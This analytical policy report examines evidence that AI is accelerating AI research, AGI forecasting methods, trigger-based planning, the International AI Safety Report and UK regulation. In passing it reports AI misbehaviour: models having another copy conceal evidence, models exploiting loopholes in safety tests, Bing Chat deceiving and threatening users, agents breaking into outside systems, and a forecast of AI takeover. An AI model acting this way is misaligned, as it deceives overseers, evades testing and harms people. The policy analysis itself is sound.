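The difference between 1.9 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had already set a trigger at 2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. The policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it.

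METR's interval is too wide to decide between them, and its comparison period differs slightly from the policy's. If progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was slower than the fastest earlier rate, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against the threshold, which leaves the company to assess itself. A government trigger would have the same problems unless its drafters specified the comparison period and what should happen when the interval includes the threshold. They could, for instance, require a review once the upper end of the interval passes two.

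### From a doubled pace to a feedback loop

The largest question is whether this acceleration will cause further acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If the two contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives:

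speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Without a boost to compute, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on roughly 10 times. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported in the Slack polls, but those polls are too weak to confirm her estimate.

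In Cotra's calculation, AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at the doubled rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If that help stayed at 10 times, progress would gradually slow down again. Cotra expects better models to provide the extra help and speed up progress further, and writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the fizzle model could also produce a year of progress at twice the old pace before it levels off.

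METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. This may be the most important redaction for officials, because the analysis bears directly on whether the loop will continue.

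### The fourteen proposed metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics that would have given officials a wider view. They rated most of the measures they described by how feasible and commercially sensitive each would be. Several deal with the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. AI might narrow the gap by giving people better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more code than they can review.

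Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best together. For instance, if a company let AI into more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work, the combination would be more worrying than either figure alone. Some of what companies and METR published later in the year comes close to what they proposed:

| Proposed metric | Nearest evidence by November 2026 | Main weakness |
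|---|---|---|
| Performance on AI research tasks | METR's time horizons | Tasks cleaner than real work |
| Staff views on productivity | Polls at Anthropic, survey at OpenAI | Self-reported |
| How researchers spend their time | Work on safety and alignment at OpenAI, up 77% from January to September | Counts effort, not results |
| AI subversion incidents | Cases OpenAI shared with METR, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence | Individual cases, not a rate |
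| Distribution of computing power | Training data Anthropic showed METR | Anthropic could redact it |

The third row bears on one of Chan and colleagues' main concerns, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. OpenAI's increase came from new hires and from existing staff who moved to safety work, so it doesn't show whether AI has this effect. Some of the other metrics would be easy to supply. For example, Chan and colleagues write that a company need only calculate capital's share of its research spending and publish it.

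### What nobody yet measures well

Research judgement is on the upper rungs of CSET's ladder. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks. Models did worse on broader tests in 2026. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, specialists attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor mostly to people, although one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. Together with the two rejected papers in the trials by Kirgis and colleagues, these results suggest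 that AI is still worse at research judgement than at engineering. The 2025 experiment doesn't contradict this, because picking the better of two ideas is a narrower task than coming up with a good one.

In most of these cases, though, researchers were judging work that might replace their own, and they may prefer ideas that resemble theirs. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better at choosing ideas, but he was not at all sure he would stay ahead for long.

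OpenAI's success rates are some of the best evidence so far on messy tasks, because they come from real work. They cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they can't show whether a model learns a job over several months. Outsiders also can't check how OpenAI decided that a task had succeeded.

Officials also lack regular measurements of the gap between internal and public models. One of Anthropic's models finished training in July and was still unreleased at least three months later, in early November. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study earlier in the year. The companies can therefore give outsiders access to these models, but officials who want to measure the gap every quarter would need them to do so on a schedule.

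### Did better data narrow the disagreement?

The new data changed some minds about the present. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the debaters at CSET's workshop, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was well above that. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* also describes how the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reconsidered their forecasts after METR's report. Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security improve.

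Two weeks after METR's report, Naam used the new company data to argue that forecasts of this kind greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Toner and colleagues had warned that each camp could fit new evidence into its own view, and both largely did. Both can accept that AI has become very useful for engineering and remains weaker at judgement, but they still disagree about whether its usefulness for engineering will soon overcome that weakness.

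The data did make that disagreement easier to test. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's rate of progress should stay high or rise through 2027 as better models help researchers more. If Naam is right, success on long, real research tasks should keep falling further behind METR's trend. An official could check both predictions each quarter using the growth of a capability index that includes unreleased models and the success rate on a fixed mix of research tasks. Only the companies can supply these figures. OpenAI wrote in its November update that governments should require AI laboratories to track and publish such indicators.

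## RAND's review of AGI forecasts and its advice to plan by triggers

An official who received figures like OpenAI's every quarter would still have to decide what to do when one of them changed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) reviewed the main methods of forecasting AGI and concluded that none is mature enough to justify planning around one date. They advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans.

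Language models drafted most of the review. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, and the team corrected the drafts over dozens of exchanges. The drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so each co-author checked every reference before publication. Sarma and colleagues saw no consistent slant in the errors. But the companies that make these models also make some of the boldest claims about AGI, and a reviewer can spot a false reference more easily than a missing argument. The feedback offers some protection against such omissions, since it came from people including Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree strongly about where AI is going.

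### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to ask AI researchers. In 2022 their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2060, and a similar survey a year later gave 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the median answer in the 2023 survey was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

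In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that AGI would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median had moved to about 2033. Metaculus settles the question with specific tests, which set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. This probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys.

Other forecasters build models of computing power. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Analysts who have since updated such models with newer trends get about 2030. The main weakness of these models is that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. A training requirement 1,000 times the estimate would delay the date by about four years if affordable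 computing grew fivefold each year, but by twenty years if it doubled every two years.

Tom Davidson's 2021 model for Open Philanthropy starts from the history of attempts to develop major technologies. It uses variations on Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have not happened yet. After *n* failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is:

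chance of success = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

If each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, an early landmark of AI research, counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. It doesn't reach 50% until 2097. Davidson's own central dates were earlier, around the middle of the century, or as early as the 2030s when he allowed for the rapid growth of computing in AI research. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt.

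Sarma and colleagues also treat the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure, which was more than $300 billion a year, as an implicit forecast. But the companies that spend the most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, and some may spend mainly because they fear a competitor will reach AGI first.

Surveys, crowd forecasts and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues rate this shift as a highly robust signal, but any specific date as a weak one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters follow the same news and often read one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, which could make them all wrong in the same direction. Experts have also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, and the 2047 date was 24 years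 away at the time of the survey that produced it.

### Faults in the forecasts

Part of the disagreement comes from people predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a company has an AI system with some ability, then people put it to use, and then it changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In planning exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

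Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. A study of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Few outsiders have tested the influential models that forecast AGI from computing power, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort to reproduce the models' results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions.

Benchmarks quickly become too easy to distinguish well between leading models. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years, but GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Human experts score around 90%. Many leading models then clustered in the high 80s. Some of the improvement may not reflect greater ability, because GPT-4 may have seen the test in training. When researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 could guess the missing option 57%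 of the time.

Funding from an AI developer can also compromise a benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Gordon Moore's prediction about chips became a target for the whole industry, because companies expected to lose customers if they fell behind it. Predictions of AGI could also attract money and talent, or lead governments to intervene. This makes it harder to know afterwards whether a forecaster understood the technology or helped bring about the result.

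### How shorter forecasts have fared

Defenders of numerical forecasts can reply that people can test forecasters without waiting for AGI. They can ask forecasters to predict next year's benchmark scores or company revenues, publish the answers and count the errors. Someone who says only that the future is uncertain gives them no predictions to check.

Forecasts so far have consistently been too low, at least about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews 38 questions that have resolved since its 2022 forecasting tournament. Respondents underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored significantly higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Sarma and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts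 of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, a published record of errors had helped machine learning researchers become more accurate, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

The best test of a single year comes from a survey that the newsletter AI Digest ran on progress in 2025. Epoch AI compared the 421 forecasters' median answers with the results:

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
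|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
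| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but some look better than they were because of the starting values. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so people who answered after that had much less of the increase left to predict.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, only partly because the survey had given forecasters an old figure for OpenAI's revenue. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

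Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. One event can't show that 30% was wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. They gave 60% and 65% to similar increases for cyberattacks and for AI acting autonomously, and both happened. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The three median forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the group, but on this evidence its forecasts of danger were less useful to an official than its forecasts of test scores.

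Half of these forecasters expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a good record over one year doesn't show whose date for AGI to trust. Someone can expect fast progress on tests and still think the tests miss most of what people do at work.

The AI Futures Project, which worked on the review, also recorded its own forecasts in advance. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project calls this useful and invites readers to do it again for 2026, with added questions on how much AI speeds up work. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already cited their forecasting records in *AI 2027*. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that anticipated chatbots, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but this list leaves out his failures. Lifland's first place on the leaderboard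 of RAND's forecasting programme is better evidence, because the programme scored its forecasters on questions they hadn't picked to show their successes.

AI 2027 explains in a footnote that its scenario depicts roughly the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely date when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. An official who took 2027 as the median would have thought the authors more certain of an early date than they were.

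Large panels of experts avoid relying on one person's record, but they don't remove the disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of 81% or more of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Hiring more experts would give an official a steadier average, but it wouldn't make the experts any less unsure.

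Most forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of the warnings from AI company leaders. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* later acknowledged that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. In spring 2026, the institute repeated its 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, and the panel raised its estimate.

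The institute has also corrected its own reporting. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched reality, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the scenario's probability. It changed the wording after a reader noticed the error. Officials could have made the same mistake, but they could also have caught it by reading the question.

### What RAND advises

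Sarma and colleagues want agencies to include a rapid arrival of AGI among the events they plan for. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They still want officials to pay attention to forecasts, but they want forecasters to answer more useful questions. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. A forecaster could instead estimate when AGI would arrive with and without government restrictions on chip exports.

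Many people argue that governments should assume AGI will come soon, because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a government that did nothing could face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, much of the early preparation will still have been worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues accept much of this argument but point out that acting too early can also do harm. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. Sarma and colleagues also warn that almost any safety spending looks justified if its defenders only have to mention a possible catastrophe.

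They therefore sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical staff, testing capacity and international forums are worth having on almost any timeline. Aggressive safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is some way off. Officials who choose policies that depend on timing should state what they are assuming and when they will check it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to defence. It advises the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open, without trying to win a race or to slow it down.

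When to act also depends on the policy area. Security agencies should respond when a model first shows a dangerous ability, because an AI system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Officials therefore need access to models before release, which Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal did not allow. Support for research and training should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it wastes money. Help for workers can wait until wages and employment change, but legislators have to set up the benefits and retraining schemes years beforehand.

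Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing plans. Officials should question their assumptions about slow progress if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

The second trigger is hard to apply to the figures from 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index stood at 26% in August, about halfway to 50%, but Claude was already writing most of Claude Code's own code in 2025. An official who counted code might think the trigger had already been met, while one who counted research projects would not. Officials who reviewed the trigger every September could also notice it late. If Anthropic's index rose as much in the six months after August as in the six months before, it would pass 50% early in 2027, more than half a year before that September's review. Sarma and colleagues recognise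 the general problem and want much more frequent monitoring in case AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

Sarma and colleagues also weaken this advice in their own chapter on strategy. They caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because officials can't foresee which thresholds will matter or what they should do when a model passes one. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and beaten many difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. But that history could also support using trip wires, since no law required anyone to act on those milestones. A sensible compromise is to commit to a review and leave its outcome open. Sarma and colleagues come close to this by recommending triggers for reassessment, but they don't say which office should hold the review or how soon it should report. They are more specific about measurement,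 for which they name possible funders such as the National Science Foundation.

### Comparing plans without a forecast

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called *robust decision making* for choices of this kind. Analysts begin with a proposed plan instead of a prediction. They test it in many possible futures, usually on a computer, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then adjust the plan, test it again and show decision-makers what each version gains and loses. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in any particular one.

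One way to compare plans is by their *regret*, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best available plan would have cost in that future. Sarma and colleagues recommend robust policies but do no calculations, so the example below uses invented costs. They include the price of the policy and the damage it fails to prevent, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | AI reaches a plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Largest regret |
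|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (75) | 75 |
| Prepare, with triggers | 5 (5) | 8 (0) | 40 (15) | 15 |
| Commit fully now | 30 (30) | 20 (12) | 25 (0) | 30 |

Preparing and setting triggers is the plan that keeps the largest possible regret smallest. It is the best choice only if progress is steady, but it is never more than 15 worse than the best choice. Doing nothing is best if AI reaches a plateau but disastrous if progress accelerates.

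The result depends on the trigger firing in time. Suppose it fires late, because a company kept its figures private or the agency spent months arguing about what they meant, and the cost under acceleration rises from 40 to 80. The trigger plan's largest regret is then 55, and full commitment is the better choice. The two plans are equal when the cost under acceleration is 55, so in this example a trigger can fire somewhat late and still be worth having.

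Forecasters can also fault the method for ignoring how likely each future in the table is. If all the costs under acceleration were ten times higher, the largest regret of the trigger plan would rise to 150, while that of full commitment would stay at 30. Full commitment would then rank first even if acceleration had a one-in-a-million chance. This is the problem Sarma and colleagues described, in which a possible catastrophe justifies almost any spending.

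Probabilities solve that problem if people can agree on them. With the original costs, and with a plateau and steady progress equally likely, the trigger plan costs less on average than full commitment unless the chance of acceleration is above about 55%. If the trigger fires late, that threshold falls to about 25%. Better forecasts are therefore most valuable to a government that reacts slowly. If forecasters disagree over whether the chance is 10% or 40%, officials with a reliable trigger would do better with the trigger plan either way, but officials with a slow one would do better with it at 10% and with full commitment at 40%.

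### The forum in the Capitol

On 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, national security bodies, universities, industry and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss what the government could do without first settling when AGI will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation in Washington, held the forum with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Democratic congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part, as did experts from RAND.

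The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that speakers disagreed about what AGI is. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that could leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third as a system that automates automation. Participants also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and some warned against basing policy on any single estimate. But most agreed that uncertainty made early planning more important, because the risks could grow quickly once AI systems worked more independently.

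They were most united on "no-regrets" actions, and the federation drew up six options from the discussion:

- define advanced AI by abilities that matter for security, such as automating research, and agree on signposts for them
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems
- run war games and write contingency plans
- set up trusted channels through which companies share information and report incidents
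- create a coordination hub for the whole government, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies, especially those that supply chips and other parts

Some of these are small commitments. An agency could run a war game in a few weeks and learn something from it even if AI then stopped improving. A new coordination hub is a much bigger commitment because it would have its own staff, budget and rivals in other agencies, and Congress might well regret it if AI reached a plateau. "Low-regret" would be a more accurate name for most of the list, since even the cautious plan in the table has some downside when nothing happens.

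The federation offered the six options for discussion, without deadlines or budgets. Of the six, its signposts are closest to triggers. One signpost is the ability to work independently "over long horizons". Before an agency could use it, somebody would have to decide whether that means a week of work or a month, and who must act when a model can do it.

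## The International AI Safety Report and the dispute over waiting for evidence

The forum in the Capitol advised one government, while many governments support the International AI Safety Report. The report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to back a shared assessment of what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses. Seventy-five experts contributed to the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

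Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the project. Nominees from more than thirty countries and international bodies comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. People on both sides of the dispute over the pace of AI worked on the 2026 edition. Sayash Kapoor was a writer, Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Helen Toner and Eli Lifland reviewed it informally.

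The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. This restriction probably helps governments with very different laws support the same document, but officials won't find a proposed law, a trigger for action or a responsible office in it. The report does call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", and it advises officials to monitor indicators such as AI's performance on real-world tasks. CSET and RAND give similar advice but also list possible actions.

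### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. Officials who act too early may impose useless or harmful measures that may be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Researchers were still unsure how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work would hinder those novices. Government restrictions on the models might have burdened medical research unnecessarily, but if governments had waited for proof of the danger, it might have come only after an attack.

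The report's wording and emphasis have changed since the first version in 2024, which left officials to judge how much "prudence and caution" to show towards ambiguous risks and often avoided confident views because scientists had not reached a consensus. The January 2025 edition covered many subjects, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped those subjects and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, because its writers think the dilemma is worst where scientists understand least. It also added forecasts and scenarios to show officials how different the future might be.

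Waiting doesn't always improve the evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing had become harder since the previous edition, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. They used sources published before December 2025, when the best models completed software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success. At the rate of growth they reported, models would have needed about a year and a half to reach three hours. Mythos managed that by May 2026, three months after the report came out.

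### Four futures to 2030

The scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Longer tasks, as a useful assistant that is still poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
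| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with broad human direction | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as well as people or better, including pursuing broad goals independently | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible but don't say how likely each is. They report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. An official who sees only the scenarios might give acceleration a 25% chance because it is one of four, or ignore it because it sounds the most extreme.

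By late 2026, the first scenario, in which AI stops improving soon after 2025, already looked doubtful for software work. Recent models can reportedly finish some tasks that take a person about a week. Progress could still stall at this higher level, so officials need to update the scenarios as well as decide which one they are in.

### The case against waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that demands strong evidence before regulating may make that evidence harder to get. Stephen Casper later helped write the 2026 edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report.

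They first describe gaps in the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on them, so outside researchers could learn little from them. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. For instance, they can count a model's openly offensive statements but have more trouble detecting subtle prejudice in its choice of words. A good record is also weak evidence about a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

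Industries have also used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues cite the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote three calls for better evidence before action. A cancer doctor made the first to Congress in 1965, about tobacco. Fred Singer wrote another in 1990 to oppose action on climate change. The third comes from a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill.

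The resemblance shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the letter's signatories were doing so. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing it. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties. Ozone depletion is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

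Casper and colleagues respond to the dilemma by treating two kinds of rules differently. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while *process regulation* governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce evidence and usually cost much less.

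They propose fifteen measures of this kind. Governments could, for example, require developers of the most advanced models to:

- register each model, even if nobody outside the company will use it
- have independent third parties assess its risks
- document how much computing power they use and where it is
- document any procedures they have for shutting a model down
- report serious incidents promptly

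They also want courts to be able to compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. Companies now have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's worried email against them. If every developer had to keep records, a company with unusually sparse records would look careless in court. This might work, but some participants at CSET's workshop warned that strict disclosure laws could put company lawyers in charge of what officials hear. Those lawyers could also fill the compulsory records with harmless detail.

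Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that large developers had already promised to do much of this. Others might worry that the information would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues think that would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

### A high bar for strong measures

Much of this was a response to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published in 2024. They wrote that policymakers should adopt "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also wanted research on AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do without it. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information available in any library, its marginal risk is close to zero, and a rule against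 providing that information would have drawbacks but prevent almost no harm.

Bommasani and his co-authors also proposed a blueprint that would match policies to different conditions in society. A detailed version could work like a set of triggers. But Casper and colleagues found the proposals too vague for anyone to know when researchers had carried them out. Such vagueness is a serious problem for a standard of evidence, because opponents of a law can keep asking for more evidence if nobody has specified how much is enough.

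Casper and colleagues also criticised the article for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies. Readers had good reason to want the names, though the authors' affiliations don't affect whether the case for measuring marginal risk is sound.

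In 2025, the same seventeen researchers and three others returned to the subject in *Science* with *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. The three who joined them had all worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and California passed a transparency law later that year. So at least some people who ask for evidence are willing to work on rules at the same time. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both the *Science* article and Casper and colleagues' objection.

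The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and a look at transparency requirements, though it did not say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues did not ask for immediate strict limits on AI. They differ mainly on whether governments should make companies produce evidence before anyone has shown how dangerous the companies' models are.

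Even a process rule can fix a mistaken assumption in law. Suppose a legislature requires developers to register every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was near the top of the range in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. After four years, a model as capable as those the legislature had in mind would need far less:

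| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computing power needed after four years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | One-sixteenth of the threshold |
| 3 times | About one-eightieth |
| 6 times | About one thirteen-hundredth |

Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because the only downside they see is that some companies may do unnecessary paperwork. They overlook that a threshold can also exclude capable models that developers trained cheaply. Officials who relied on the register would then wrongly think they knew about every powerful model. The legislature could avoid most of this problem by letting an agency revise the threshold every year, but it would have to write that power into the original law.

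### Britain's postponed bill

The British government had better evidence about advanced AI than most other governments. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and helps run the secretariat for Bengio's report. According to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute's yearly budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times that of its American counterpart.

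The Labour government that took office in July 2024 also promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues thought a draft bill might appear within a few months. By their count, Britain had adopted only one of their fifteen measures, the testing institute, while the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. By September 2026 the bill had not appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July.

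Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems that summer. Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI that would ban superintelligent AI, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill had little chance of passing without the government's support. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson conceded that existing laws, such as those on data protection and product safety, might not "always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop". The remark suggests that some future capability would justify new rules, but ministers had not specified which.

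In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes a response from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

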